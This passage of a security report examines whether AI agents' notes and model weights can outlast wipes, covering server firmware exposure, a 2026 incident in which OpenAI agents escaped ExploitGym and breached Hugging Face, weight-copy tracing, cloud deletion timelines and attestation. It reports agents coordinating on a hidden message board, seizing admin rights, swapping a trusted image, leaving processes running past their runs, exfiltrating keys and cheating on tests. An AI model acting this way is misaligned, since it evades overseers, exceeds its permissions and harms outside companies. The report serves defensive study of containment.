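Moore, who founded the security company runZero, also measured how many BMCs anyone can reach over the public internet, though there is rarely a good reason to expose one. The scan found 83,659, plus 27,796 addresses that looked like decoys, which researchers and companies set up to attract attackers. An academic census in 2013 counted about 100,000 exposed controllers. The methods differed, but thirteen years of warnings seem to have made little difference.

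Old flaws have lasted too. Of the 40,634 addresses that answered the standard remote-management protocol, 59% would give a stranger data that could help them guess an administrator's password. Researchers published this weakness in 2013, but it remains because the protocol's specification requires the behaviour.

TechSpot puts Moore's count at more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of them with at least one critical vulnerability. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a separate count by the company Lava, which included equipment in AI data centres. Lava's total is less than half of Moore's, presumably because the two looked for different products or signs.

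The figure for BMCs inside corporate networks is more relevant to a well-run AI company, which should keep its own there. Moore's scan of such networks covered 126,761 BMCs, and nearly 29% had a critical flaw, according to TechSpot. A private network keeps outsiders away from these controllers but protects them less from software already running on the server, because the server and its BMC are connected inside the machine. Eclypsium warned that this connection often requires no login. Moore therefore recommends blocking the server's access to its BMC and giving each controller an isolated network connection.

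None of these surveys counted infections, and most of the exposed or flawed BMCs may never have had an implant. There is some evidence that attackers do exploit such weaknesses. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that several server makers use, to its list of exploited flaws. The listing does not establish that anyone left code in the firmware.

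NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security team found in BMC firmware. The team developed working exploits for nine of them and warned that a compromised BMC could give an attacker lasting access to a whole fleet of servers.

Finding flaws is also getting easier. Moore's project used language models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. In one month it processed 38 billion tokens and produced 123 confirmed findings. Most of the leads were wrong, and the models' work still needed testing on real hardware. But firmware has long had some protection because few people had the time or skill to study it, and that protection is weakening. Defenders also benefit, provided that operators install the fixes. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to set up a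 formal patching process for every brand of BMC they own.

### Firmware chips and model files

Manufacturers rate flash chips in megabits, eight of which make a megabyte. A 256-megabit chip, a common size for a main board, holds 32 MB, and a one-gigabit chip, which is large for a BMC, holds 128 MB. Published firmware files, such as NVIDIA's for its switch, are similar in size, and the HPE iLO firmware that Moore examined is a single 24 MB file.

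Model files are far larger:

| Model | Size of the weights | Number of 128 MB chips to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.6 GB | about 490 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 554 GB | about 4,300 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, at half a byte per parameter | 1.4 TB | about 11,000 |

This assumes the chips are empty, but in a working server the firmware takes up much of the space, and the machine will not run without it. The 374 firmware files that Moore collected from those 40 manufacturers total 61 GB, slightly less than the weights of Gemma 4 31B alone.

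A very small language model could fit in tens of megabytes, but it would be nothing like the models that AI companies try to protect, and it could not do the work of a modern agent. The documented implants were programs small enough to fit in firmware that controlled a machine or loaded other software. Agent state could also fit, because a login token or a page of notes takes up only a few kilobytes. No one has reported finding agent state in firmware, but firmware is hard to inspect, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than a size limit would be.

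The closest example involving AI is a warning from Binarly. Its January 2026 announcement said that code in firmware could survive the standard preparation of a server for a new customer, and might let an attacker reach that customer's "proprietary data and models". In that scenario, the firmware contains the attacker's program, and the model weights are in their usual places, on the drives and in the accelerators' memory.

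## Has agent state outlived a wipe in practice?

Agent state has outlived routine wipes in at least one well-documented case, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026. The agents' notes and files lasted because they were stored in a shared service that the wipes did not cover. When OpenAI rebuilt that service, the notes disappeared, but agents set up a new message board on the replacement within three days. No public account of the incident describes agent state surviving in firmware or on an erased drive.

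Agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. Along the way, OpenAI ended large numbers of runs, replaced a service and later rebuilt a whole cluster, so there is a record of what agents could still use after each step.

OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes findings from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

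| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message to other agents in OpenAI's package service |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the service offline and brings up a fresh replacement |
| July 8 | Agents start new message boards on the replacement |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and its first repairs |
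| July 19 | Agents running a different model reuse files that earlier runs left behind |
| July 20 | OpenAI begins a much larger clean-up |

### Notes that outlived their containers

OpenAI gave each run its own container and did not intend agents in separate runs to communicate. The agents sometimes needed to install software, and OpenAI did not want them downloading it directly from the internet, so it used Artifactory to run an internal service that fetched packages and kept copies. But many runs used the same service with the same login.

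On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding notes like this the next day and added their own. According to OpenAI, the shared login already let them write to the service, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. OpenAI also found that agents often first wrote such notes as a kind of external memory or to test a system, and that other agents then came across them.

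The bug-fixing agent in the earlier example could also keep notes outside its container, but in a code repository its owner knew about. At OpenAI, the notes were in a place meant for software packages.

The best figures on scale come from the board that agents started in July. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. In the main board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. The agents split larger files into pieces, so the investigators had to reassemble at least 5,855 files from more than a million entries. The part of the cache that held the board had about 20 million entries. An initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the entries that were not messages came from ordinary package use.

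One exchange shows how little an agent needs to take over another's work. The agent that founded the main board had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder posted a file of its findings, and the new agent decided it could skip a check the founder had already made. The founder was still running at the time, but the file would have been just as useful if the founder's run had ended.

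Agents' containers also crashed and reset occasionally, which was an accidental test of a small wipe. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but did not affect what the agent had posted. One agent found messages from itself that it did not remember sending. Some agents seem to have started backing up their notes to the board because of the resets. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board. The resets also erased parts of the transcripts, so the investigators lost some evidence even though the notes agents had posted survived.

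Some agents left small programs running to report to the board after the agents had submitted their answers. Wijk and colleagues identified 351 such messages, although some early ones were false alarms. In a related case, a background program posted a message about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript stopped. The transcript may have been incomplete, but the container was evidently still running. An operator who ends an agent's run should therefore check that the container has stopped too.

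At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The board remained, and after July 13 a later group of agents found it and adopted its convention of signing messages to prove who had written them.

None of this required agents to try to keep themselves running. Agents sometimes agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help others. One got permission only on the condition that it accepted "permadeath". The agents mostly wanted to cheat on their tests, and the board helped them do it. But wiping a run achieves less when its results are already stored elsewhere.

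### A new board after the rebuild

By late June, agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. They created user accounts and installed plugins, small programs that run inside it, so they had now left persistent code as well as notes. Their activity became so heavy that the service failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found the accounts and plugins, took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6.

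OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the notes disappeared only as a side effect. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised service, closed the known weaknesses, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on July 7.

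The rebuild seems to have worked as a wipe. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the replacement started fresh, with none of the old messages. Neither source describes an old note, account or plugin reappearing on it. The old notes still existed in the storage OpenAI had kept, but agents could no longer read them.

The first message on a new board appeared at 16:01 on July 8, less than 63 hours after the replacement came online. An agent that did not know about this board started the main one at about 23:00 that evening. Both boards used the package service differently from the earlier notes, so blocking the old method would not have stopped them.

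OpenAI points out that the agents behind the new board had been trained while the earlier one existed. Training changes a model's weights so that behavior that earned a high score becomes more likely. Replacing the package service did not change the weights, so a habit learned in May or June would still have been there in July. On this explanation, the model reintroduced the habit after the wipe.

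There is some evidence for this. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. OpenAI believes the behavior began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official tool, and that some agents then applied the same approach where no such tool was available.

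But a capable model with no experience of message boards might also have started one in these agents' circumstances. The agents shared a service, could see traces of one another's activity in it, and often had a task that nobody could solve. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The founder of the main board also seems to have worked the idea out step by step. It discovered that it could create entries in the service, noticed that other agents were using the service, and posted a request for help about seven hours after creating its first entry.

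A surviving note is another, less likely possibility. OpenAI's timeline records agents coordinating on a second copy of the package service on June 17, but does not cover what happened to that copy in July. If it stayed in use, agents could have found old messages there. The founder's recorded reasoning contains no sign of this.

OpenAI could help settle the question by running the same tests on a fresh package service with one version of the model saved before May 12 and one saved after June, then comparing how often each starts a board. No one has published such a test, and Wijk and colleagues could not have run it because OpenAI had withdrawn the model from use. Until someone runs it, the most reasonable reading is that training made the new board more likely and the circumstances made it easy.

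Agents in this incident also invented the same thing more than once. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with mailboxes to solve a different problem, apparently without having seen the first one. This time the idea spread. Erasing the record of an idea therefore gives little protection when copies of the same model can come up with it again within hours.

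The rebuild did set the agents back. Their weights might have carried over a habit of leaving notes, but there is no sign that the new agents could recall particular old messages, and they had to collect information and tools again. They also lost their administrator rights over the service and did not regain them until July 13. Fixes that OpenAI made at the same time as the rebuild probably caused much of that delay.

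### Files reused by a different model

On July 13, agents obtained a key that let them create their own administrator credentials for the package service. They left the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the cache that anyone with access to the service could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in a separate test found these files and used them to regain administrator access.

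These agents ran a different model. According to OpenAI, it belonged to the same family as Astra, then the company's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. Restricting one model therefore doesn't make the files it leaves behind harmless. A KV cache is normally useful only to the model that produced it, but a person or any capable model can use ordinary text and code.

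OpenAI also notes that the agents did not need to maintain an implant, because they could create new credentials at any time. The leftover files in the cache did nothing for six days, then gave control of the service to the next agents that read them.

This case does not show that agent state can survive a wipe, because nobody wiped the package service between July 13 and July 19. The files outlasted the runs that created them, but they did not go through a rebuild. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft of the key, so it had no particular reason to rebuild the service again. The only detailed account is OpenAI's own, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation stopped at July 13.

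OpenAI found that agents had also sent a signing key for the service to an outside site, so deleting the files would not have been enough. Someone with that copy could still have used it after a complete rebuild that kept the same key. Changing the key makes every copy useless, including undiscovered ones.

### An altered image in the cache

The package service also stored the images that OpenAI's systems use to create containers. Starting on July 9, agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted image with one of their own. If OpenAI's test system had created or restarted a container from that image, it would have run the agents' version. Restarting from a stored image is the usual way to return a container to a clean state, so a wipe would have installed the altered code.

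OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any run had used the altered image. The swap was the closest the incident came to reintroduction through an image registry.

Wijk and colleagues describe a similar project, in which agents prepared easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and placed these versions in the cache so that a reset might load them. The agents also tried to cause resets, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13.

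One of these prepared copies disappeared from the cache, and the agent responsible for it didn't answer messages. A teammate that had kept its own copy announced that it planned to upload the file again, allowed time for objections, and then did so. The example is minor, but it shows why responders may achieve very little by deleting agents' files while the agents are still running. Any agent with another copy can put them back.

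### How OpenAI cleaned up

OpenAI began its second clean-up by stopping the agents' ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, after a security alert at 12:03. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They reimaged the machines they knew to be compromised and began full rebuilds of the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

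OpenAI then went further than it had two weeks earlier, on July 6, when it replaced one service and tests resumed the next day. This time it first cut off the research containers' access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment. It also locked down the checkpoints of the models involved.

| | July 5–6 | From July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Replaced, with known weaknesses closed | Removed from the research containers' environment |
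| Machines and cluster | No rebuild reported | Known compromised machines reimaged, full rebuild begun |
| ExploitGym tests | Resumed within days | Stopped and blocked |
| Models | Stayed in use | Locked down |

From July 9 to July 13, agents kept some of their files, including credentials, in another person's account on an outside storage service. Wiping OpenAI's machines could not have deleted those files, so OpenAI had to arrange for their removal separately, after preserving copies.

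On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in those copies and contacted the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. This helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted everything immediately, it would have lost evidence of what else needed cleaning.

On July 19, agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the system where OpenAI stored them. Rebuilding the machines would not have cancelled these secrets, so the only safe assumption was that all of them needed replacing.

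Outsiders know less about the clean-up than about the message board. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded the clean-up, and nobody else has published an independent check of it. In its report, OpenAI says it had started the full rebuild, and gives no test results for the finished system.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure

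Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a fairly conventional response. The company removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked its container images and published software packages and reported them clean. The rebuild depended on this check because an altered image could have reintroduced the attacker's code.

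The agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed off one route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. A partial clean-up would therefore have been risky.

The eventual rebuild covered about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarizes the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, prepared the post-mortem with Hugging Face's help. The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercises across the company's systems. In these exercises, known as capture the flag, the aim is to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so the code looks like malware even when it can do no harm outside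 the exercise. Hugging Face's staff had trouble telling it apart from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system, and they rebuilt wherever they had any doubt.

The figure of a third includes systems that Hugging Face could not confidently clear, some of which may have contained nothing worse than exercise code. It could also leave out something harmful that looked innocent. For both reasons, it is not an estimate of how much of Hugging Face the agents infected. The more useful finding is that an experienced team with direct access to the machines could not reliably identify harmless leftovers by examining them.

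Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis separated real damage from decoys and showed which credentials the attacker had touched. But a log only records the attacker's actions that the system detected, so it can't establish that every file left on a machine is safe.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) drew a similar lesson in the press release for its report, which used a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders. The Alliance warns of "hallucinated artifacts", false traces that an AI has made up, and advises companies to rebuild from known-good images rather than reconstruct steps that may never have happened. SANS, a security training organization whose staff contributed to the report, repeats the warning. Human attackers leave misleading traces too, but a large group of agents can produce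 far more of them, often unintentionally. That makes rebuilding more attractive than it would be after an ordinary break-in, even leaving cost aside.

### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that notes survived in a shared service is strong. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and identified a likely author for six of the other seven. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

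The counts and some of the individual stories could be inaccurate. OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models involved in the incident, and they caught it making mistakes. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had held administrator rights over the service and could have changed or deleted messages. But these problems are very unlikely to account for a board with tens of thousands of messages.

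Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. This suggests that other companies' models also leave notes for other agents. But a message board is evidence of survival only if it outlasts something meant to clear it, and no other laboratory seems to have published a case in which agent state returned after a deliberate wipe. Few laboratories may have looked for such cases. OpenAI's response leaders did not grasp the significance of its message board until after agents had broken into another company.

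The incident provides no evidence that agent state can survive in firmware. Agents gained full control of several machines, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that they altered any firmware. The agents had little reason to try while a shared service was available. They may also have had little opportunity, because many of the affected systems ran in public clouds, where a customer's software normally cannot change the physical machine's firmware. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has described checking firmware during its clean-up, and rebuilding from images would not have replaced the firmware.

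The only old notes known to have survived the July 6 rebuild were in storage that OpenAI had deliberately kept, so the incident did not test whether notes can survive on an erased drive.

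## How can an operator know that every copy of the weights is gone?

An operator can rarely be certain that every copy is gone, because a search covers only the places someone thinks to look. The operator can delete every copy it has a record of and, if it encrypted the stored copies, make them unreadable by destroying one key. Neither step affects a copy that someone decrypted and took elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI tried to lock down one family of models. Six days after it had apparently finished, it found another checkpoint still running.

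### How one model becomes a hundred copies

Suppose a company trains a model the size of Llama-3-70B, with 140 GB of weights. If it saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, as in MLCommons's smaller example, a 30-day run writes more than 4,600 checkpoints. The company keeps 30 of them, one from each day, and deletes the rest.

It then puts the finished model on 20 servers to answer users' requests. Each server holds one copy on a drive and another in accelerator memory, which adds 40 copies. Twelve researchers load the model for experiments, and the software leaves a copy in each researcher's cache. The backup system saves the model folder every week and keeps the last 13 backups. Administrators take four snapshots (frozen copies of a whole drive) before risky upgrades. Another team trains the model further for particular jobs, producing five fine-tuned versions, and saves a full set of slightly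 changed weights for each. Two partners get copies for testing.

That comes to 106 copies, all made through ordinary work, and probably nobody knows about all of them. The training team knows about the checkpoints, but the person who runs the backups may not know that one of the folders contains a model. Cloud storage adds more copies that the operator cannot count. Google Cloud says it may keep redundant copies of customers' data in several data centres, and that it moves data between sites automatically when conditions change.

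A company can search for exact copies of a model by checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, but converting the model to a smaller format or training it a little further changes the checksum. To find these altered versions, the company needs a record of which model each file came from, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct later. Whether a fine-tuned version counts as a copy depends on why the company wants the model gone. A thief would find it almost as useful as the original, and if the original behaved dangerously, the new version may too. An adapter, by contrast, contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them.

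Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many copies are missing from the list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a scan of the company's storage finds 90 copies, a review of its access logs finds 80, and 75 of them appear in both. Then

estimated total = 90 × 80 ÷ 75 = 96

The searches found 95 different copies between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only one. They actually missed 11, because the two partners' copies and nine of the researchers' caches are in places that neither search covers. The formula assumes that finding a copy in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Both searches usually miss copies that are hard to find, so the estimate tends to be too low.

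### OpenAI's lock-down in July 2026

After OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, it set out to retire the main model behind the attack and related models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By July 23 | All workloads using the model family have reportedly stopped, and OpenAI has locked the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
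| July 29 | OpenAI finds another checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shuts it down |
| Later | OpenAI moves the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removes the available copies from their original locations and begins changing the keys |

OpenAI does not explain why anything was left to stop on July 25 if every workload had stopped two days earlier. The derived models may not have counted as part of the family at first, or the earlier reports may have been wrong.

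The checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29 was in use, so it left a trace in traffic records. A copy that nobody is running leaves no such trace, so an operator has to search storage to find it. OpenAI has not published how it searched, how many copies it found, or whether anyone outside the company checked the result. Its phrase "available copies" may not cover copies that it could not find or reach.

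The conditions were also fairly favourable. Few of OpenAI's staff used the main model, the company had never intended to release it, and the response had the attention of senior leaders. Finding every copy of a model that thousands of employees and several partners had used for a year would be much harder.

OpenAI contained these models instead of deleting them. It calls this "quarantining" the main model's weights, and it left open whether it would use the models again under tighter restrictions. One good reason to keep them is that testing whether training taught the agents to build message boards requires the earlier and later versions of the model. But a quarantined model can still be stolen or put back into service by mistake.

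Rekeying, or changing the encryption keys, doesn't protect copies the operator has missed unless the operator also destroys the old key. Until then, anyone with an old encrypted copy and the old key can still read the weights. OpenAI had begun rekeying when it published its report in August, but has not described how it handled the old keys.

OpenAI has tightened its controls since then. In August, it listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its precautions for Astra. On November 18, it announced a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is a big improvement for stopping a misbehaving model, but it doesn't help find stored copies, because stopping a model leaves its files where they are.

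### How long deleted files stay in the cloud

Google Cloud's deletion policy, last updated in May 2024, describes four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer deletes a file, a project or an account | – |
| Recovery period | Google marks the data for deletion but may keep it recoverable in case of a mistake | Marked within 24 hours as a goal, then up to 30 days |
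| Active systems | Google frees the space and overwrites it over time, or destroys the encryption key | Generally about two months |
| Backups | Old backups that contain the data expire | Up to about 180 days |

If a company deleted a checkpoint on January 1, Google's commitment might therefore not cover every copy until the end of June.

The early part of this period carries more risk than the rest, because the file may still be recoverable through the customer's own account. In March 2024, Google began keeping deleted files in its main storage service recoverable for seven days by default, partly to protect customers from malicious deletion, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. Customers can change this setting. Until the recovery period ends, a person or agent with sufficient access to the account could restore the weights. After that, only someone with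 access to Google's internal systems would have a chance of recovering them.

After a cloud subscription ends, Microsoft keeps the customer's data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it, then takes up to 90 more to delete it, including cached and backup copies, for a total of up to 180 days. When a customer with an active subscription deletes individual files from Microsoft 365, the company's office software, Microsoft sets a 30-day limit for removing the content. This limit matters more for an agent's documents than for model weights.

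Customers can check very little of this. The Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* advises them to verify deletion themselves, and its example for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a command that lists the files in a folder. AWS explains, in a passage quoted in TechTarget's *How Azure AWS Google handle data destruction in the cloud*, that deleting a file first removes the link between its name and its contents, usually within seconds. Nobody can then reach the file remotely, and AWS reclaims the space for other uses. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the data is gone, because the list would be empty once the link was removed, whether or not anything had overwritten the data.

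In a cloud-computing scenario from NIST, "delete" can mean anything from returning the space for reuse to overwriting the data several times. The scenario also assumes that the provider either keeps no redundant copies or deletes all copies at the same time. That assumption is unrealistic, since under Google's timetable backups can outlast the active copies by months.

For everything beyond the file list, customers rely on contracts and auditors. AWS, for example, says that outside auditors verify its procedures. Large providers have strong commercial reasons to keep their promises, and an audit is good evidence that they generally do, but it doesn't establish what happened to a particular checkpoint.

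### One key for each model

Encryption lets a company make copies of a model unreadable without finding them. The company can apply cryptographic erase to a whole model, not just a single drive, by using two layers of keys. It encrypts each stored copy with a separate data key, then encrypts all the data keys with one master key for the model. Each time a server opens a copy, it must use a key management service to decrypt the data key. If the company destroys the master key, the service can no longer decrypt any of the data keys, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups and copies the company has forgotten.

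Encrypting the weights and then destroying the key would solve much of this problem in the cloud. AWS recommends this method for customers who need more than ordinary deletion, and Tenable's *Decommission Data and Media Securely* repeats the advice. Google notes that destroying a key makes the data in a backup unrecoverable even before the backup expires.

The key should protect one model and nothing else. AWS keeps no record of what a customer has encrypted with a key, so a company that used one key for several models could easily destroy more than it meant to.

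A key deleted by mistake can't be recovered, so the providers delay deletion. AWS makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days, 30 by default. During that time nobody can use the key, but the customer can still cancel the deletion. AWS then logs the deletion, and this dated record is better evidence than an empty file list.

During the delay, a company can also look for forgotten copies by setting an alarm that goes off when any program requests the key scheduled for destruction. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key first and watching the logs for failed requests. If a process runs once a quarter, the company should wait until it has run. Google warns that even this cannot guarantee that nobody needs the key. An alarm might have led OpenAI to its low-traffic checkpoint sooner, but only if a server had tried to load the weights again, because a server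 that had already loaded them would not have needed to request the key.

For the 106 copies in the example, destroying the master key would have these effects:

| Copies | Number | Effect of destroying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, backups and snapshots | 47 | Unreadable, if the company encrypted them this way from the start |
| Files on the 20 servers' drives | 20 | Unreadable once the servers disconnect the drives |
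| Weights in accelerator memory | 20 | None while the service runs |
| Researchers' caches | 12 | None, if the software saved them unencrypted |
| Fine-tuned versions | 5 | None, if the team saved them under other keys |
| Partners' copies | 2 | None, if the partners received readable files |

Destroying the master key, as in the second row, has no immediate effect on a drive in use, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. When a server connects to an encrypted cloud drive, AWS unlocks the drive's data key and keeps it in the server's hardware until the drive is disconnected. The loss of the master key takes effect the next time someone tries to connect the drive. The company should therefore stop the servers as well, which also deals with the 20 copies in memory. That leaves 19 copies to trace one by one.

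Most of those 19 exist because someone with permission opened the weights and saved them again. In a post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI suggested that future hardware might make it possible to encrypt weights so that only particular accelerators could decrypt them. Researchers and partners could then run the model without ever having a readable file.

Copies of the key are the other weakness. Google backs up all its customers' key material, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, and a destroyed key can remain in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction date. With the default delay of 30 days, a key can therefore remain for up to about 75 days after the request to destroy it, which is still less than half the time Google allows for backups of the data.

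Customers who manage their own keys have more to check. AWS does not remove a deleted key from the backups of a company's dedicated key hardware, so the company must delete those backups too. If the company uses an outside key manager, deleting the AWS entry does not delete the outside key. If it created a key itself and imported it into Google's service, anyone with a copy of the key and enough access to the account, including the company, can restore the destroyed key by importing it again.

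### Orders to delete a model

A regulator that orders a company to delete a model has more trouble confirming the deletion than the company does, because it cannot see the company's storage. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faced this problem in 2021 with Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking, and had indefinitely kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos.

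The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the Everalbum settlement was the first in which the FTC required a company to delete both improperly obtained data and what it had built from that data. Earlier orders had let companies keep the resulting algorithms, according to the law firm Weil (2021). Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the new approach to making a company give up money it had earned by deceiving customers. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, Everalbum did not have to pay anything unless it broke the order. Deleting the models was therefore a large part of the penalty.

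The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Renaming or converting a model would not exempt it, and a fine-tuned version would probably be covered too. To comply, Everalbum had to know which data had gone into each of its models.

As proof, the order required the company to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The penalty gives whoever signs the statement a strong reason to look carefully, but an honest executive could still sign it while a copy remained in a backup that nobody had listed. The statement is also weaker proof when it comes from a company that had allegedly broken its last promise to delete something.

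In its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition, the FTC required the company to direct third parties to delete images and the algorithms developed from them. This requirement covers copies held outside the company, but Rite Aid still has to know who received them.

### Weights that anyone can download

None of these methods can recall weights that a company has published. If Moonshot AI removed Kimi-K3.1-Pro from its download page and destroyed every copy on its own servers, people who had already downloaded the model could still run it, change it and pass it on. Moonshot would have no list of these people.

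OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its quarantined model soon. If that happens, the quarantine will still keep one badly behaved model out of use, but it won't stop other people from getting those abilities.

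## How can a reused machine be shown to be clean?

An operator can get good evidence about the main firmware and software that a reused server starts with, but only weak evidence that nothing else remains on it. The first kind comes from attestation, in which the server signs a report of what it has loaded. Operators can use attestation today, though some components don't yet support it. To show that nothing else remains, an operator would need a proof of secure erasure, which fills a device with random numbers so that it has no room for old data. Researchers have made this work on tiny devices but have only begun to try it on AI hardware.

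### How a server reports its own firmware

Because altered firmware can deceive the software above it, attestation starts from a root of trust, a small part of the machine that everything else depends on. Manufacturers either make it impossible to change or make sure that it verifies any change before accepting it. On many servers it works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the server loads and signs reports about it. The process has five steps:

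1. At power-on, the root of trust calculates a hash of the first firmware (a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge) and records it in the TPM. It may also check the manufacturer's signature and refuse to continue if the check fails.
2. That firmware calculates the hash of the next program, records it and starts the program. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.
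3. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The TPM signs the recorded values together with that number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with a list of known-good ones.

The TPM combines each new hash with what it has already recorded:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

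Software can add to this record but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it started. Changing one bit of any program changes the final value, so the bit that Eclypsium altered in its SoftLayer test would have shown up if something had measured the BMC's firmware.

The verifier also needs correct values to compare against. TianoCore, the project behind the EDK II firmware code, points to an industry standard for publishing them, the reference integrity manifest. Intel says the same measurements can help control access to assets such as encryption keys. An AI company could therefore withhold the key to a model's weights until a server passes the check, so a machine with altered firmware could not decrypt them.

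*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, explains that processors, network chips and accelerators such as GPUs can already provide proof to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's guidelines for firmware, known as SP 800-193, tell manufacturers how a device should withstand an attack. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, asks for three abilities:

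- Protect: the device accepts new firmware only if the update is authentic, and it guards the settings on which its security depends.
- Detect: the device notices when its firmware or those settings have changed without permission.
- Recover: the device restores a good copy, for example from a second flash chip.

The last two matter because protection sometimes fails. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that many devices rarely or never receive a firmware update, so a flaw in the protection may go unfixed for years.

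Regenscheid's public draft of 2017 defines three grades for a whole machine. A "Protected" machine resists unauthorized changes but may be unable to repair itself, a "Recoverable" one can detect damage and repair it, and a "Resilient" one meets all the guidelines. Every device the machine needs to start and run has to qualify, so one weak component can disqualify a server. A device without its own root of trust can rely on a stronger device nearby, as long as that device meets the guidelines.

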